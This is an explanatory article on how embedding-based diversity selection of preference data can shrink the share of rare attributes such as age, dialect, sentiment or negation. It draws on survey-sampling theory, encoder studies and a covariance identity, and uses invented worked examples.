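# How embedding-based diversity selection can lose rare attributes from alignment data

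## Preference data, embeddings and survey samples

Embedding-based diversity selection reduces a large pool of training examples to a smaller set that still varies widely. A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an algorithm uses the distances between embeddings to drop examples that resemble each other or keep examples that lie far apart. Developers of language models use such methods on several kinds of data, including alignment data, the judgments that steer a model towards answers people prefer. Some attributes, such as a dialect, a disclosed age or an unusual reason for liking an answer, occur in only a small share of the pool. Selection can remove most of the examples that carry one of these tail attributes while the remaining set still looks varied by every distance the algorithm computes.

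### Preference pairs and what they train

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of many models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it was worth checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair records this preference but not the reason for it, which could have been accuracy, caution or length.

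On the older of the two main routes, pairs first train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The whole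 procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They showed that the best possible language model under the penalised objective already implies a score for every response: the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start of training, times a constant $\beta$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the language model on the pairs directly:

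$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it takes larger steps on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

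Both routes average a loss over pairs, so the make-up of the dataset matters. An attribute present in 2% of the pairs accounts for 2% of the terms in that average, or 1% if selection halves its share. Its effect on the model need not fall by exactly half, since DPO gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. The standard preference model also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. In practice, annotators differ in values and expertise, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the learned reward and produce a model that suits its intended users poorly.

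### Why teams cut the pool

Human judgments are expensive, so a team with a million prompts and money for fifty thousand comparisons has to choose its prompts before anyone labels them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift towards using language models as judges, partly to reduce this cost, but cheaper labels don't reduce the compute needed for training. RLHF involves training several models and generating new responses throughout training. DPO needs much less compute, though the model still has to process every additional pair.

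Redundancy is the other motive, and preference data provides direct evidence of it. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by how much the predicted preference varies between responses to the same prompt. DPO on the top 10% of prompts produced a better model than DPO on all of them, even though the full-data model had trained on more than six times as much data when it peaked. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected pairs by their difficulty for the model, and training on its subsets often matched training on the full data across four preference datasets.

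Both papers show that a pool can shrink a great deal with little loss in performance, but neither selects by distance between embeddings, so their results don't show whether diversity selection removes the right examples. Both also evaluate on general benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0, which average over many requests. A model could get noticeably worse for a small group of users while its score barely changed.

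### Embeddings, similarity and clusters

An encoder is a pretrained model that turns a text or an image into a vector, called its embedding. Among the language models that Liu and colleagues list, the vector representing a prompt with its response ranges from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3.

Three numbers are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose a runner who mentions being 24 asks whether ibuprofen is safe after a long run. A second runner asks the same thing in the same words, but mentions being 79. A third person asks how to repot a fern. The two runners need somewhat different answers, because kidney trouble, stomach bleeding and other medicines are bigger concerns at 79. Let an invented encoder give these embeddings:

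- the 24-year-old runner: (10, 0, 1)
- the 79-year-old runner: (10, 0, 3)
- the fern owner: (0, 10, 1)

The first number responds to medicine, the second to gardening and the third to age. Real encoders seldom have coordinates with such tidy meanings.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two runners, the dot product is 10 × 10 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 103, the lengths are about 10.05 and 10.44, and the similarity is 0.98. The fern owner's similarity to either runner is 0.03 or less. The third coordinate alone is enough to tell the runners apart by age, but the age difference barely affects their similarity. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) reports the same pattern for emotion in real text encoders.

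The k-means algorithm sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, $k$. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. When every vector has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the two runners' prompts lie about 0.19 apart and the fern prompt about 1.4 from each. With $k = 2$, a bad start would put one centre on each runner's prompt. The algorithm then assigns the fern prompt to the 79-year-old's centre, which is very slightly nearer, and moves that centre halfway towards the fern prompt. The 79-year-old's prompt is now 0.7 from that centre and only 0.19 from the other, so it switches clusters. The algorithm ends with both runners' prompts in one cluster and the fern prompt in the other. A rule that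 keeps one prompt per cluster must then drop one of the runners' prompts, and nothing in the rule favours the older runner's.

Distance-based selection has three main families. Deduplication removes any example whose embedding is nearly identical to that of an example it keeps. Cluster balancing groups the pool into clusters and samples from them more evenly than random sampling would. Coreset selection looks for a small subset, the coreset, that can replace the whole pool in training, for instance by keeping every example in the pool close to a selected one.

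Practical systems often mix distance with other signals. *Data-DPO* (2026), a selector for post-training data, combines the preferences of the model it is selecting for, a quality requirement and the diversity that each further example adds, measured on embeddings. In a test on Vision-Flan, a collection of instructions about images, it still beat random selection by 5 to 7 points in overall performance with a different encoder when it kept 5, 10 or 15% of the data. This suggests that average quality holds up when the encoder changes, but it does not show whether the selection kept rare attributes, especially in preference pairs.

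### The vocabulary of surveys

Survey statisticians have a long-standing interest in how a small set can stand for a large one, and much of their vocabulary carries over. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that collecting labels resembles running a survey. They concede a difference of purpose: a survey estimates some quantity in a population, while labelled data teach a model to predict. But across the whole dataset, they argue, the population's views should still be represented. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, who work at the statistical offices of the Netherlands and Spain, apply the ideas of population, frame and sample to training sets in general. For preference data the terms translate roughly like this:

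| Term | In a survey | In a preference-data pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Everyone the survey should describe | The people and requests the finished model should serve |
| Sampling frame | The list that gives access to them | The pool |
| Coverage | Whether every part of the target population can enter the sample at all | Whether every kind of user, request and judgment has pairs in the pool |
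| Stratum | A group defined before sampling, such as a province | Pairs grouped before selection, for instance by an attribute |
| Inclusion probability | The chance that a given person enters the sample | The chance that the selection keeps a given pair |
| Design weight | One divided by the inclusion probability | The number of pairs in the pool that one selected pair stands for |

The target population is the hardest of these to define. Eckman and colleagues leave open whether it should be the people who use a model or the people the model affects. A team that never decides has no basis for judging whether its pool is incomplete.

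A preference pool is also an imperfect match for a sampling frame. Statistics Canada's guideline *Coverage and frames* treats duplicates as frame errors because each unit should appear on the list once. In a preference pool, two nearly identical pairs may come from different people with the same question. They are duplicates only if the unit is a text rather than a person's request.

An invented pool of 10,000 preference pairs illustrates the last two rows of the table. Of these pairs, 8,000 are in a dense region of the embedding space, and 200 of them carry a certain tail attribute. The other 2,000 are in a sparse region, and 10 of them carry it. Suppose a team treats the two regions as strata and draws 1,000 pairs at random from each. Each pair in the dense region then has an inclusion probability of 1,000/8,000, or 1/8, and a design weight of 8. Each pair in the sparse region has an inclusion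 probability of 1/2 and a weight of 2. The weights of the selected pairs add up to 8,000 and 2,000, the true sizes of the regions. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* uses the same arithmetic for a sample of 25 students from a school year of 100, where each sampled student represents four students.

Many selection algorithms violate a condition that this arithmetic depends on. According to Statistics Canada's *Sampling*, probability sampling requires every unit in the survey population to have a known and positive inclusion probability. A rule with no random step gives each pair a probability of either 1 or 0. The selected pairs then all have a weight of 1, the rejected pairs have no defined weight, and no reweighting of the selected pairs is guaranteed to recover what the rule left out.

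### Frame error and selection error

An attribute can be missing from the data before any selection algorithm runs. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey that draws households from a list of telephone numbers, so households without a telephone can never be selected. Such frame error can arise at several points in preference data, because a pair exists only if somebody supplied the prompt, a model generated the two responses and a judge compared them. For example, a judge cannot prefer a kind of answer that no model generated.

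Preference data also depends on who labels it. Eckman and colleagues note that 22% of the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi, a mix unlike the population of the United States or the world. They also cite studies in which labels varied with the labellers' characteristics. Conservative labellers flagged anti-Black language less often, and age and education affected whether people saw Wikipedia comments as attacks. They call the resulting distortion selection bias, since certain people end up doing the labelling. When a team selects from a finished pool, this bias is already in the sampling frame.

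Selection error is the further difference between the pool and the set the team keeps. Part of it is due to chance. Survey statisticians call this part sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The rest is systematic, because the rule keeps pairs with the attribute more or less often than other pairs. A larger random sample does not correct this bias.

Suppose that 5% of requests in the target population carry the tail attribute. In the invented pool, 210 of 10,000 pairs carry it, or 2.1%, so the frame has already lost more than half of the attribute's proper share. If selection then reduces the share to 1%, this second drop is selection error, and it is the only drop that comparing the selected set with the pool will reveal. A selection that reproduced the pool's proportions perfectly would still leave the attribute at 2.1%. Puts and colleagues make the general point that a sample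 can represent its frame well and still yield a poor model if the training population differs from the target.

Repairing the frame usually means collecting new data, from people or about subjects that the pool lacks. Selection error is easier to fix, because the team chooses the rule and still has the rejected pairs. But if the rule uses only embeddings, whether it keeps the 79-year-old runner depends on which attributes the distances between embeddings reflect.

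## Which attributes the distance between embeddings leaves out

An attribute can fail to influence a distance-based selection for three reasons, which the two runners who asked about ibuprofen illustrate. First, the attribute may be missing from the text. If the older runner had not mentioned being 79, an encoder could at best have guessed the age. Preference pairs also leave out a good deal, including who the annotator was and why they preferred one response. Second, the attribute may be in the text but not decodable, meaning that no classifier could read it from the embedding. This would happen if the prompt gave the age but the encoder turned both prompts into the same vector. Third, the attribute may be decodable but hardly expressed in the distance, as in the original example, where the age barely changed the similarity.

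Selection methods that use only distances can miss an attribute such as age if it has little effect on the distance between embeddings, even when a classifier could detect it. This is also the easiest of these failures to overlook, because a team that checks its encoder by training a classifier will find the attribute in the embeddings and may wrongly conclude that the selection takes it into account.

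### Sentiment in eleven encoders

*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* measured both properties for sentiment. It tested eleven encoders, released between 2021 and 2026 and ranging from about 22 million to 4 billion parameters, without changing their weights. The test sentences came from two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, in which each sentence is labeled positive or negative.

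To measure decodability, the study trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. The probe learned from 4,000 sentences in each collection and then classified sentences it had not seen. To measure expression in the distance, the study introduced the Attribute Alignment Gap (AAG), the average similarity of pairs with the same label minus the average similarity of pairs with different labels:

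$$\mathrm{AAG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(e_i,e_j)\mid y_i=y_j\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(e_i,e_j)\mid y_i\neq y_j\big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. A gap of 0 means that, on average, sentences with the same label are no more similar than sentences with different labels.

Probe accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 77.4% for MiniLM, the oldest encoder, to 91.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the largest. The gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.064 across both collections and was 0.029 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B on SST-2. Newer and larger encoders made sentiment easier to decode but did not consistently widen the gap.

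For each test sentence, the study also ranked the other sentences by similarity and used mean average precision to measure how high those with the same sentiment ranked. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 50. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.3. The sentences it places nearest to a test sentence therefore tend to share its sentiment, but much less reliably than the model's probe accuracy would suggest.

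### Why a small share of the variance has little influence

The amount that the embeddings vary in each direction explains this. The study drew a line from the average embedding of the negative sentences to that of the positive ones and measured how much of the total variance lay along it. The share was 2.4% for MiniLM, 4.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 6.6% for Harrier-0.6B (a 2026 encoder from Microsoft) and 6.7% for E5-large.

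If the embeddings have a total variance of $V$, the average squared distance between two texts drawn at random is $2V$. Perpendicular directions each contribute to that average in proportion to their variance, so a direction with 4% of the variance accounts for 4% of the average squared distance, and topic, wording, length and everything else account for the other 96%.

Suppose that the average squared distance between reviews is 1, half the reviews are positive, and the sentiment direction accounts for 4% of the variance. Suppose also that all positive reviews sit at one point along this direction and all negative reviews at another. A linear probe that uses only this direction can classify every review correctly. But the average squared distance is 0.96 between reviews with the same sentiment and 1.04 between reviews with opposite sentiment, which correspond to cosine similarities of 0.52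 and 0.48. If two reviews discuss the same film, the shared topic can easily reduce the distance between them by more than a difference in sentiment increases it.

The study acknowledges that the size of the gap needs careful interpretation. Some encoders place nearly all texts at high similarity to each other, so a difference of 0.02 means more in them than in encoders with widely spread similarities. On SST-2, E5-large had a gap of 0.023 and BGE-large one of 0.060, yet their rankings scored almost the same, at 72.2 and 73.0. The gap is also an average over all pairs, whereas a rule that removes near-duplicates acts only on the closest ones. A small gap is a reason to check whether the nearest neighbours of texts with an attribute share it, but does not prove that those neighbours are random with respect to it.

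### Attributes other than sentiment

The same study measured nine more labelled attributes with three of the encoders. The probe column below gives the accuracy for Harrier-0.6B minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

| Attribute | Probe gain, percentage points | Gap, MiniLM | Gap, E5-large | Gap, Harrier-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 62.9 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
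| Subjectivity | 42.8 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Emotion, six kinds | 35.6 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Emotion in tweets, four kinds | 33.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Stance on climate | 10.7 | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Sentiment in tweets | 9.7 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Irony | 4.6 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Offensiveness | 0.3 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| Hate speech | −1.6 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

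Even topic has a gap of only 0.02 to 0.08, which the study treats as evidence that the mismatch affects every kind of attribute. But the study also says that topic dominates the geometry of these encoders, so a gap of this size evidently doesn't mean that embedding distance misses the attribute. Comparing gaps within one encoder is more informative. In each of the three encoders, the gap for topic is roughly four to five times the gap for sentiment in tweets, although the two figures come from different kinds of text.

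By contrast, for hate speech and offensiveness, the probe on Harrier-0.6B embeddings did essentially no better than guessing the most common label, so these attributes were not decodable by this test. Giving more weight to some coordinates would probably not help a selection preserve them.

An experiment with conversations provides a partly independent check. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, gave three chat models 30 invented personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject. They then tried to identify the persona from the models' internal vectors, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Linear probes scored 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80 on the three models, while a nearest-neighbour method using cosine similarity scored 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Keeping only the ten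 directions with the most variance slightly lowered the nearest-neighbour scores, while keeping ten directions learned from the persona labels raised them to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71. This fits the variance explanation, because the directions that identified a persona were not the ones along which the vectors varied most.

However, when Sun and colleagues repeated the test on single film-review sentences with five levels of sentiment, the probes scored only 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the neighbours, and keeping the learned directions lowered the score in two of the three models. This fits poorly with the large mismatch for sentiment in the eleven encoders. The two studies used different vectors and measures, which may explain the discrepancy, but a result for one attribute and one encoder clearly can't be assumed to hold for another.

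Dialect is closer to the rare attributes that matter in alignment data. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared sentences in Standard American English with versions of the same sentences in other American dialects. The embeddings of these matched pairs were more similar than those in any of its comparisons with perturbed or translated text. The paper used this comparison to check that the sentences kept their meaning, so high similarity was a good result. But a selection method that treats high similarity as redundancy can mistake a request in a dialect for a duplicate of the standard version. People who write in a dialect may also ask about different things, which would make their requests less similar to standard ones than these matched pairs are.

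### Facts, numbers and negation

The older runner's prompt is a copy of the younger one's with a single fact changed. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built a benchmark of 83,263 cases around such changes. In each case, a language model produced two versions of a text. One copied the original almost word for word but altered a fact, for example by replacing magnesium with beryllium. The other kept the facts and changed the wording. The 80-million-parameter encoder F2LLM-v2-80M placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

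That percentage partly reflects how the benchmark was built. The rewrites averaged 574 words, while the originals and altered copies averaged 116. The longer a rewrite was relative to its original, the further it fell behind. Rewrites trailed the altered copies by an average of 0.119 in the quarter of cases with the least expansion and 0.217 in the quarter with the most. Even the least-expanded quarter included rewrites more than three times as long as the original, so it is unclear how the encoder would rank versions of equal length.

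Length alone can affect similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same comments to different lengths and found that the average similarity between BGE embeddings rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With another encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so the effect of length depends on the encoder. The test compared comments of equal length, so it doesn't reproduce the mismatch in Adeola's benchmark.

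The similarity of 0.992 for the altered copies involves no long rewrites and is the more useful number for deduplication. A rule that treated everything above 0.95 as a duplicate would discard most of these copies. However, the figure comes from one small encoder and from texts in which the altered fact was a small part of the whole.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on numbers. Each of their 1,000 finance questions set a condition, such as owning over 15% of a company, and came with two answers that were identical except for the number. An encoder succeeded when it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the incorrect one. Average accuracy was 0.54, against 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.56 for encoders built on large language models and 0.51 for older encoders. Accuracy on two-digit whole numbers, the format of most people's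 ages, was 0.525.

To pass this test, an encoder must place the embedding of "20%" closer to that of "over 15%" than the embedding of "5%" is, which requires some representation of order. An encoder could place the two answers far apart and still fail. A smaller experiment by Deng and colleagues bears more directly on distance. They put the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared the embeddings for neighbouring numbers. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the similarities were bunched close to 1, much more tightly than when they embedded the numbers alone. The rest of the sentence apparently outweighed the number, though neighbouring numbers such as 78 and 79 differ much less than 24 and 79 do.

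It is less clear whether the numbers can still be decoded from the embeddings. The study also trained a regression to recover them and reports an adjusted $R^2$ above 1 for every encoder. Adjusted $R^2$ can exceed 1 only when the regression has more inputs than there are test cases, so these scores do not show how well the numbers could be recovered.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested how encoders handle negation, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A tool negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white", and Cao checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to its partner. Among the pairs rated least similar, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the encoders, but this is not a serious failing because the partner was usually about something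 else. The negation was closer in 51.57% of cases when the pair's rating was between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in about 23% when the partner was a close paraphrase, rated above 0.8.

So these encoders register negation, but often less strongly than an ordinary change of wording. The tool made only simple negations, which leave almost every other word in place, and this is where surface similarity is most likely to outweigh the change in meaning. Preference pairs can differ in the same way, as when two responses share most of their words but one recommends a medicine and the other advises against it.

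### What contrastive training rewards

Most general-purpose encoders learn their distances through contrastive training on pairs of related texts, such as a search query and a passage that answers it, or a title and its article. At each step, the encoder embeds a batch of pairs, and the loss falls as each text moves closer to its partner relative to the other texts in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains one question about ibuprofen, paired with its answer, and other pairs about ferns, mortgages and football. The model can match the ibuprofen question to its answer by topic alone, so placing a 24-year-old's question far from a 79-year-old's would barely reduce the loss further. If both questions were paired with the same general answer, separating them could even raise the loss, because one of them would have to move away from that answer. The same applies to sentiment when a favourable and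 an unfavourable review of a film are both paired with the film's description.

*Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the datasets used for this training. Datasets for retrieval, inference and textual similarity mostly reward shared words, topics or literal meaning, and few of their examples depend on stance, implication or social context. On seven datasets that test such meanings, a baseline that represented texts only by their tokens averaged 62.2% accuracy. Older types of encoder averaged 64.8% to 69.8%, and encoders built on large language models averaged 73.5% to 75.2%. The choice of encoder therefore matters, and some of these attributes may be hard to decode from embeddings as well as weakly reflected in the distance between them.

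*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) showed that the choice of matching and non-matching examples affects which features an encoder learns and which it suppresses. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proved that features that make examples easy to tell apart can crowd out others when the embedding has too few dimensions. In its experiment on images of handwritten digits with an added signal, enlarging the embedding reduced this suppression. The result is evidence of how an encoder can lose an attribute, but it doesn't establish that any particular text encoder has lost one for this reason.

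A control in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* gives a similar result. Jina-v5-small has separate modes for retrieval and classification. Switching it to classification raised its sentiment ranking score on SST-2 from 63.2 to 73.8, but the gap only grew from 0.039 to 0.043, so sentiment was still not a large part of the distance.

### When style or language dominates

Encoders separate texts by style better when their training pairs share a style instead of a topic. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on style tasks, including authorship, dialect and the demographics of writers. STAR and LUAR-MUD, two style encoders trained on pairs of texts by the same author, scored 25.9 and 20.0 on a clustering scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose encoder, scored 2.7. Even the best encoder recovered the groups only partly. Most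 of the benchmark's datasets concern individual authors, so the scores reflect personal style more than dialect.

General-purpose encoders can also separate texts strongly by some attributes. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) clustered senators' tweets together with summaries of bills and found that some clusters came mostly from one source. In a multilingual encoder's embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, the direction of greatest variance separated the two languages almost perfectly. The nearest text was the same case in the other language for only 17.8% of the summaries. This share rose to 74.8% after Fan and colleagues removed linearly encoded language information from the embeddings.

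They suggest that training on batches from a single source is partly responsible. An encoder that rarely has to match texts across sources can place each source in its own region with little increase in its loss. Distance-based selection can then easily pick out a language, even if few examples in the pool are written in it. This strong separation by language can hide other attributes, since two prompts about the same medical problem may lie far apart merely because one is in French.

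### Correcting the distance

When an attribute can be decoded from embeddings, further training can make the distance between them reflect it. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* added a small network to each frozen encoder and trained it on the 4,000 sentiment labels to pull sentences with the same sentiment together and push those with different sentiment apart. Training took seconds on an ordinary processor. For Harrier-0.6B on SST-2, the gap rose from 0.034 to 0.512 and the ranking score from 73.6 to 91.8. The sentiment direction's share of the variance rose from a few per cent to between 85.5% and 96.7%.

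The new similarities agreed much less with human ratings of general similarity than the original ones did. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank, the three encoders tested fell from between 82.0 and 87.7 to between 42.4 and 47.0. Selecting data with these vectors would therefore spread the examples over sentiment but give much less control over topic. Joining the new vector to the original one limited the drop to between 2.4 and 12.0 points. The study trained this correction only for sentiment and did not use it to select training data.

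Cao's gentler correction for negation leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that help separate negations from paraphrases. The share of close paraphrases that ranked above the negated copy rose from 77.25% to 81.93%, while agreement with human ratings fell by about one point. Adeola instead retrained the whole encoder on matched rewrites and altered copies. The faithful rewrite was then closer to the original than the altered copy in 29.37% of test cases, up from 0.42%, but the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings to judge whether one sentence followed from another fell from 71% to 53%.

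Each of these corrections requires labels or specially constructed examples for the attribute it targets. A team could use the same approach to give age or dialect more weight in its selection, but it would first have to decide that the attribute matters and find enough examples to train on.

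## How a selection rule changes an attribute's share

Diversity selection can lower an attribute's share of the data, raise it, or leave it unchanged. The result depends on where the pairs with the attribute (its carriers) lie in the embedding space and how heavily the rule samples those regions.

### Equal quotas in the example pool

In the invented pool of 10,000 pairs, 200 of the 8,000 pairs in the dense region and 10 of the 2,000 in the sparse region carry the tail attribute. Suppose a team can train on only 1,000 pairs. A simple random sample gives every pair a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, so on average it keeps 21 carriers and the attribute's share stays at 2.1%.

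A team that wants more variety might instead draw 500 pairs at random from each region. The inclusion probability is then 500/8,000, or 1/16, in the dense region and 500/2,000, or 1/4, in the sparse one. The expected number of carriers is 200/16 + 10/4 = 12.5 + 2.5 = 15, which is 1.5% of the selected set. The retention ratio, the attribute's share of the selected set divided by its share of the pool, is 0.71.

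The same quotas have a different effect when the 210 carriers lie elsewhere:

| Carriers in the pool | Expected from the dense region | Expected from the sparse region | Expected total in 1,000 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dense, 10 sparse | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 0.71 |
| 168 dense, 42 sparse (2.1% of each region) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 | 1.00 |
| 10 dense, 200 sparse | 0.6 | 50 | about 51 | 2.41 |

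Each region supplies half of the selected set, so the attribute's expected share is the average of its shares in the two regions. In the first row, these are 2.5% and 0.5%, which average 1.5%. The size of the quota doesn't affect this figure, so drawing 100 or 2,000 pairs from each region would also give 1.5%.

These quotas can reduce an attribute's share by at most 37.5% on average. That happens when every carrier is in the dense region, where a pair has 0.625 times the average inclusion probability. A rule that gives some pairs no chance of selection can remove an attribute entirely if all its carriers are among those pairs.

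### Deriving the identity

The same reasoning works for any number of regions and any set of probabilities. Number the pairs from 1 to $N$. Let $A_i$ be 1 if pair $i$ carries the attribute and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability. The expected number of carriers in the selected set is the sum of $\pi_i A_i$, and the expected size of the set is the sum of $\pi_i$. Dividing one by the other gives

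$$\text{expected share} \approx \frac{\sum_i \pi_i A_i}{\sum_i \pi_i} = \frac{\overline{\pi A}}{\bar{\pi}}$$

where a bar means an average over the pool. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of $A$ is the pool share $p$, so $\overline{\pi A} = p\,\bar{\pi} + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi, A)$, and therefore

$$\text{expected share} \approx p + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, A)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

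This is exact if the rule always selects the same number of pairs. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

If the inclusion probability depends only on the embedding $z$, all pairs with the same embedding have the same probability. Replacing each $A_i$ with the share of carriers at that embedding, $P(A \mid z)$, then leaves the covariance unchanged:

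$$\text{expected share} \approx p + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(z),\, P(A \mid z)\big)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

In a real pool almost every pair has its own embedding, so it is more useful to treat $P(A \mid z)$ as the share of pairs with the attribute in a neighbourhood small enough for the inclusion probability to be nearly constant. In the example pool, the two regions serve as these neighbourhoods. The average of $\pi(z)P(A \mid z)$ over the pool is 0.8 × 1/16 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 1/4 × 0.005 = 0.0015. Subtracting the product of the averages, 0.1 × 0.021, leaves a covariance of −0.0006. Dividing that by the average inclusion probability of 0.1 gives −0.006, which is the drop from 2.1% to 1.5%.

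The retention ratio, which is the expected share divided by $p$, equals the average inclusion probability of the carriers divided by the average for the whole pool. In the example, carriers have an average inclusion probability of 15/210, or 7.1%, compared with 10% for all pairs.

Many selectors used in practice also score pairs for quality or difficulty. The version of the identity with $\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, A)$ still holds for them, but the version with $z$ alone may not. An attribute unrelated to the embedding could lose share because the pairs that have it tend to score low on quality.

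### The same identity in survey statistics

Survey statisticians arrived at this result by studying nonresponse. People who ignore a questionnaire are missing from its results much as rejected pairs are missing from a training set. If each person $k$ responds with probability $\theta_k$ and would answer $y_k$, the bias in the average answer is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(y,\theta)/\bar{\theta}$. Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* (2018) credits this formula to a 1988 paper by Jelke Bethlehem. Replacing the answer with the attribute and the response probability with the inclusion probability gives the identity for data selection.

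Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), writes the covariance between answers and response probabilities as their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The bias is zero if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if the probability of responding is uncorrelated with the answer. The maximum possible bias rises as the response rate falls. It is 0.8 standard deviations of the answers at a response rate of 60%, and it was 8.6 for a Dutch web survey that anyone could join and about 1.3% of adults completed.

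Real surveys can stay far below such limits. Flygare and Hedlin sent a questionnaire to 500 residents of Solna, near Stockholm, and obtained their incomes from the tax agency. About 41% responded. The average income was about 352,000 kronor in the sample and 383,000 among those who responded, so people with higher incomes were more likely to reply. The researchers also surveyed a university psychology department, where only 23 of 82 staff (28%) responded. The average salary was 45,012 kronor for respondents and 45,100 for everyone else. The department was small, but it illustrates how a lower response rate can do less harm when responding has almost nothing to do with salary. Similarly, a team can't tell which attributes have lost share from the fraction of a pool it discards.

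Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a related identity that needs no probabilities. Let $R_i$ be 1 if pair $i$ was selected and 0 otherwise. The attribute's share of the selected set differs from $p$ by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(R,A)/\bar{R}$, even if the selection rule is deterministic. This identity describes a selection that has already happened, whereas the version with inclusion probabilities predicts the average result of random selection.

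Meng rewrites the difference as a product of three factors. For an attribute that a pair either has or lacks, it becomes

$$\text{selected share} - p = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the pool selected and $\rho$ is the correlation between being selected and having the attribute. If the equal quotas produce exactly 15 carriers, the second factor is 3 and the third is 0.143, so $\rho$ is about −0.014. Most people would dismiss a correlation that small, yet it accounts for the loss of 29% of the attribute's share.

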